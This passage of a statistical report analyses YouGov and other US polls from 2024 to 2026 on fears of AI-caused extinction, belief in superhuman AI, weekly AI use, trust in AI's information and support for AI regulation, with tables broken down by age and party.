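| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

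Ranked by likelihood instead of concern, AI was only seventh.

On August 14–16, 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth again, but only 16% chose it. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and a meteor or asteroid with 22%. An alien invasion was chosen by 2%.

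In June people could be concerned about AI without giving up any other worry, while in August they could choose only three threats, so the drop from 43% to 16% doesn't mean that people had stopped worrying. A person worried about AI but more worried about nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would count in the first figure and not the second. In August, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, a difference within sampling error. The limit of three may also have lowered the Democrats' figure, because 56% of them chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The age gap is larger than sampling error, with 21% of under-30s and 11% of people 65 and older choosing AI.

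YouGov finds much more concern when the question is worded more broadly. In its business survey of December 4, 2025, 77% were concerned that AI "could pose a threat to humanity", including 39% who were very concerned. Four months later, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 18% were very concerned. The business survey included noncitizens and did not weight by party or past vote, but such differences in sampling and weighting are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap.

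The wording is a better explanation. A "threat to humanity" doesn't have to kill everyone, and people may have been thinking of less extreme harms. When YouGov asked about 15 such harms in March 2025, including deepfakes, loss of privacy and harmful weapons, at least 64% were concerned about each, compared with 37% for extinction. Similar wording also produced a higher figure in 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed (Meyer, 2023, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*). The 61% and the 77% can't be treated as a trend, because one question was about agreement and the other about concern.

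Asking about a broader cause has less predictable effects. In a poll of 2,177 citizens from February 18 to March 1, 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. Logically, this should be at least as high as the figure for AI, since AI is a technology, but it was four points lower than the AI figure from a month later. A gap of that size could be chance.

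### Will AI become more intelligent than people?

Belief in superhuman AI did not grow as worry about extinction returned. In March 2024, 14% of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so. The figures were 13% and 47% in March 2025, then 10% and 44% in spring 2026. The share who thought it "not likely at all" rose from 9% to 14% in the last year, slightly more than chance would usually produce. This belief also does not explain why only 27% of under-30s were concerned about extinction in March 2025. In that poll, 60% of them thought AI already was or would become more intelligent than people, the same share as in the whole sample.

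The answers again depend on the wording. In early 2026, 19% told YouGov that some technology was already more intelligent than people, nearly twice the share who said the same of AI about a month later. People may count a calculator or a search engine as intelligent. They also distinguish between kinds of thinking. According to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 44% thought AI was better than humans at questions that require factual knowledge and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% thought it was worse.

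YouGov's robot intelligence tracker covers a longer period. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes it as one of the few sources that show how such opinions have changed over time. YouGov, probably drawing on this tracker, has reported that the share of respondents who consider computers smarter than people has doubled since 2022. The polls about AI show no such increase between 2024 and 2026. Most of the change may have come before March 2024, or people may be more willing to call computers intelligent than to call AI intelligent.

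## Use, trust and support for regulation

About 23% of Americans used AI tools at least once a week in March 2024, and 37% did in spring 2026. Trust in AI changed much less over those two years. Support for more regulation rose from about two-thirds to three-quarters.

### How often people use AI

YouGov asks people how often they use "AI tools" but doesn't define the term. In the table, "weekly users" means everyone who answered "weekly" or more often.

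| Dates | Weekly users | Less often | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14–18, 2024 | 22% | 22% | 37% | 20% |
| March 15–18, 2024 | 25% | 26% | 35% | 15% |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 23% | 29% | 36% | 14% |
| March 19–21, 2024 | 23% | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 28% | 27% | 31% | 13% |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 35% | 28% | 27% | 11% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 32% | – | – | – |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 30% | 33% | 30% | 6% |
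| December 4, 2025* | 35% | 28% | 30% | – |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 37% | 28% | 26% | 8% |

The asterisk marks a different question and sample.

The March 19–21 row comes from YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a poll of 1,043 adult citizens. It also included the society question, bringing the number of March 2024 polls with that question to four. Negative answers led by 10 points, compared with 15 in each of the other three. Republicans were 8 points more negative than Democrats, rather than 18, so the party gap that month was probably nearer 15 points. Pooling all four polls still gives 44% negative.

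Weekly use of AI clearly rose between 2024 and 2025. The pooled figure for March 2024 is 23%, with a margin of error of just under 2 points, and all four regular polls in 2025 were higher by more than chance would usually produce. They averaged 31%, with no clear trend within the year. The rise to 37% in 2026 is also larger than chance would usually produce.

About 10% of people used AI at least once a day in March 2024, and between 11% and 13% did in the 2025 polls for which YouGov published this figure. The share reached 18% in spring 2026, so most of the growth in daily use came after August 2025.

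The 35% from December 2025 doesn't belong in this series because YouGov asked about use over the past year and used a different sample and weighting from its regular polls. The result falls between the August and spring figures, but it can't show when the increase happened. Another survey for business readers, on July 14, 2025, is a better check on the summer level. YouGov found that 53% of 1,500 adults had used AI and that 57% of those users did so at least weekly, or 30% of all adults.

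Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports increasing use, worsening views and low trust. This supports the direction of YouGov's results but not the exact levels, which an opt-in online panel may overstate.

### Are all the new users new?

Between the March 18–21, 2024 poll and August 2025, the share of people who reported any use of AI rose from 52% to 63%. The share who said they never used it fell from 36% to 30%, barely more than the margin of error. The share who answered "not sure" fell much more clearly, from 14% to 6%.

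If all the additional users had previously said "never", the share giving that answer should have fallen by about 11 points. Some of the growth probably came from people who had been unsure and now counted themselves as users. They may have started using AI or realized that something they already used was AI, so the increase in reported use may overstate how many people took it up.

There is some evidence that people overlooked AI in familiar products. In March 2024, only 15% told YouGov they had used facial recognition in the past month, and 15% said they had used a virtual assistant, although many phones include both. This problem affects the figures for weekly use less, but someone who starts to notice AI answers in search results could change their answer straight from "not sure" to "daily".

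The polls can't show how individual people's answers changed, because each poll used a new sample. Some people who had been unsure may have decided they were nonusers while some former nonusers started using AI, which would produce the same totals.

### What people use AI for

YouGov asked about 20 uses in March 2024, and YouGov repeated the list in April 2025. These were some of the largest and smallest changes:

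| Have ever used AI to... | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the answer to a question | 39% | 51% |
| Get clarification on complex topics | 23% | 33% |
| Provide summaries of text | 19% | 29% |
| Draft or proofread written content | 19% | 28% |
| Create or edit images | 20% | 29% |
| Get health advice | 16% | 24% |
| Amuse yourself | 33% | 33% |
| Engage in conversation for companionship | 15% | 16% |
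| Generate poetry or lyrics | 14% | 14% |
| Assist in coding | 14% | 12% |

AI use grew mostly in finding information, writing and making images. Amusement was the second most common use in 2024 but did not grow. Companionship stayed rare, and 59% of people in April 2025 said they would not consider it.

The June results were slightly lower than April's for several uses, including looking up an answer (48%). People can't undo having used AI, so these small falls are almost certainly sampling error. In June, men were more likely than women to have used AI for coding (19% to 7%) and for amusement (38% to 24%).

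Use at work grew more slowly at first. The share of workers using AI in their current job at least weekly was 24% in March 2024, 26% in April 2025 and 33% in spring 2026, when 39% said they never used it at work.

### Weekly use by age and party

| Dates | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 15–18, 2024 | 32% | 18% | 26% | 37% | 35% | 17% | 16% |
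| March 18–21, 2024 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 28% | 17% | 10% |
| March 19–21, 2024 | 26% | 21% | 23% | 42% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 34% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 42% | 17% | 9% |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 44% | 28% | 32% | 51% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 28% | 30% | 36% | 34% | 42% | 27% | 21% |

Younger adults use AI more than older ones in every poll, but the figure for under-30s has varied widely. It was 50% in March 2025, 51% in April and 34% in August. The 16-point fall from March to August exceeds the margin of error of about 11 points.

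The share of under-30s who used AI at all was 76% in March and 74% in August, so it is unlikely that a third of young weekly users gave up AI in a few months. The change was in how often they used it, with 21% choosing "multiple times per month" in August, up from 13%. Summer vacation may explain part of this, since students have less homework in August. But students made up only 6% of April's sample, so more than half of them would have had to stop using AI weekly to account for the whole decline in weekly use.

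The August sample may have included too few young AI enthusiasts, or the March sample too many. The sharp rise in young adults' negative views of AI's effects on society comes from the same two samples, so an unusual sample could have exaggerated it too. In December 2025, 51% of Gen Z adults told YouGov they used AI weekly, but the question was different, so this is weak evidence about August.

Weekly use rose from about 16% in the pooled March 2024 polls to 27% in August 2025 among people aged 45 to 64, and from 12% to 21% among those 65 and older. Both increases exceed sampling error.

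The order of the parties also changes from poll to poll. Democrats were 9 points ahead of Republicans in March 2025 and 12 ahead in April, but 8 behind in August. Only the April gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Democrats led by an average of about 4 points across the six polls, which is too little to show that one party has embraced AI and the other hasn't.

### Trust in AI's information and decisions

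YouGov asks how much people trust AI to provide accurate information, make unbiased decisions and make ethical decisions. The table shows the shares who trusted it "not much" or "not at all".

| Dates | Accurate information | Unbiased decisions | Ethical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14–18, 2024 | 45% | 55% | 62% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 42% | 54% | 65% |
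| June 27–30, 2025 | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% | 56% | 64% |

In June 2025 YouGov reported that distrust of AI's information was "growing", comparing 50% with 43% in March (its March article had rounded this to 42%). The increase exceeds the margin of error, but it had disappeared by spring 2026, when distrust was the same as two years earlier. Distrust of AI's ethical decisions dipped in December 2024, then also returned to about its earlier level.

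Trust in AI's information may have risen slightly, from 43% in March 2024 to 47% in spring 2026, but the change is within the margin of error. The share answering "not sure" fell from 13% to 8%, while distrust did not decline.

Age matters much more than party. These are the shares who distrusted AI in March 2025:

| Distrust AI to... | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
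| Provide accurate information | 38% | 50% | 38% | 31% | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 49% | 59% | 53% | 43% | 48% | 57% | 68% |
| Make ethical decisions | 63% | 69% | 64% | 51% | 58% | 71% | 79% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to distrust information from AI, and independents were 12 points more likely to. Young adults' trust in AI changed less than their use of it. In March 2024, 57% of under-30s trusted AI's information, 49% trusted it to be unbiased and 42% trusted it to be ethical. A year later the figures were 64%, 50% and 41%, all changes within sampling error.

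The lower distrust figure in the December 2025 survey, 41%, isn't a sign of growing confidence, because the survey used a different scale. YouGov asked about trust in AI's recommendations and information and offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose. On the regular scale, many of these people would have had to take a side. Distrust also exceeded trust in December, by 41% to 31%, whereas trust was slightly ahead on the regular question in both March 2025 and spring 2026.

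The December article also described trust as declining, because 25% of respondents said their trust had fallen over the past year and 21% said it had risen. Another 47% reported no change. With about 1,300 respondents, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

People were more cautious about letting AI act. While 18% would trust it at least somewhat to make a decision or take an action, 68% would never trust it to act for them without reviewing each step. In finance, 48% distrusted AI and 19% trusted it. In health and personal care, the figures were 46% and 23%, although in August more people had seen a positive impact on healthcare than a negative one. A person can welcome AI's help in medical research or diagnosis without wanting it to handle their own care. In the August 8–11 poll, 68% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist.

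### Does using AI create trust?

People who use AI often are far more positive about it. YouGov found these differences in March 2025:

| | Weekly users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to provide accurate information | 82% | 35% |
| Trust AI to make unbiased decisions | 68% | 22% |
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 55% | 11% |
| Expect positive effects on society | 56% | 19% |
| Expect negative effects on society | 17% | 50% |
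| Expect positive effects on their own life | 62% | 13% |
| Expect negative effects on their own life | 10% | 36% |

These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, also reports that the most frequent users have highly positive opinions of AI but are a relatively small group.

In its July 2025 survey, YouGov found that 82% of people who used AI at least three times a week trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. YouGov concluded that "the more people use AI, the more they come to trust it". The data don't support that conclusion, because people who already trust AI have more reason to use it. Other traits can also raise both trust and use. Young adults are more likely to use and trust AI, and in March 2025, 37% of college graduates used it weekly, compared with 24% of everyone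 else.

National trends can't settle the question either. Suppose that becoming a weekly user really did raise a person's chance of trusting AI's information from 35% to 82%. Weekly use rose by 15 points between the March 14–18, 2024 poll and spring 2026, so trust should have risen by about

0.15 × (82 − 35) ≈ 7 points

It rose by four points, with a margin of error of about 5.5, which is compatible with both that effect and no effect. Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same people before and after they started using AI. Better still, they could give a randomly chosen group access to AI and compare that group's trust with everyone else's.

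Pessimism about AI grew even among frequent users. In June 2025, 27% of weekly users expected AI to have negative effects on society, up from 17% in March. The June results imply that the share among everyone else rose from 50% to about 56%. Weekly users may have changed their minds, or newer users may have been less enthusiastic than earlier ones.

### Support for more regulation

Despite its title, the March 19–21, 2024 poll on AI regulation did not ask whether AI needed more regulation. YouGov asked instead about the technology industry, and 58% wanted more regulation, including 20% who wanted much more. Most people also supported specific rules for algorithms, the automated procedures behind many online services and decisions:

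- 81% supported requiring companies to be transparent about the algorithms they use to recommend content.
- 73% supported requiring regular audits for bias and discrimination, including 83% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans.
- 60% supported regulating algorithms in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, mortgages and health care, with 18% opposed and 22% not sure.

YouGov had asked about regulating AI itself a few days earlier, in its March 14–18 poll. In that poll, 67% supported more regulation of AI, a higher share than for the technology industry, and twice as many people wanted much more regulation of AI as wanted much more regulation of the industry.

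| Dates | Much more | Somewhat more | Total | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14–18, 2024 | 41% | 26% | 67% | 19% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 34% | 34% | 68% | – |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 41% | 30% | 71% | 14% |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 38% | 35% | 73% | 10% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 48% | 27% | 75% | 11% |

In March 2025 YouGov reported that the share of Americans wanting "much more" regulation of AI had risen from 34% to 41% since December. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce, but it only returned the figure to its March 2024 level. Total support for more regulation rose from 68% to 71%, well within the margin of error, so the change between the two polls was mainly in how strongly people supported regulation.

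Total support rose from 67% in March 2024 to 75% in spring 2026, a change larger than sampling error. "Not sure" answers fell by the same eight points. Among people who gave an opinion, support barely moved, from 83% to 84%. Strong support grew to 48% in 2026, the highest figure in the series. No more than 6% wanted less regulation in any of the four polls with full results.

| Want more regulation | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
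|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: much more | 50% | 38% | 36% | 25% | 34% | 49% | 51% |
| March 2025: total | 83% | 65% | 66% | 63% | 63% | 75% | 80% |
| April 2025: much more | 43% | 40% | 29% | 36% | 34% | 39% | 41% |
| April 2025: total | 79% | 68% | 71% | 65% | 69% | 72% | 84% |

Majorities of every party and age group wanted more regulation. Support was 17 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in March and 8 points higher in April, but only the March gap is clearly larger than sampling error. The age gap in total support was similar in both polls, while the gap between the oldest and youngest adults in "much more" answers shrank from 26 points to 5. Total support is therefore a more reliable measure of age differences than strength of support.

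Many Americans want more AI regulation but doubt that the government can do it well. In the March 19–21, 2024 poll, 26% were confident that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 65% had little or no confidence. Since 67% wanted more regulation that month, at least 32% must have wanted it while doubting the government's ability to provide it. In the same poll, 28% were confident that companies would develop AI responsibly. Confidence in the government was 15% among people 65 and older and 40% among those under 30, although older people were more supportive of regulation in 2025.

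When YouGov asked in spring 2026 about the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed the block, 31% supported it and 30% were not sure. The nine-point lead for opponents exceeds the margin of error of about 6.6 points, but far more people were unsure than on the general question about regulation. The result also doesn't show which level of government people would prefer to regulate AI, because both those who wanted federal and state rules and those who wanted to leave AI entirely to the states would oppose the block.
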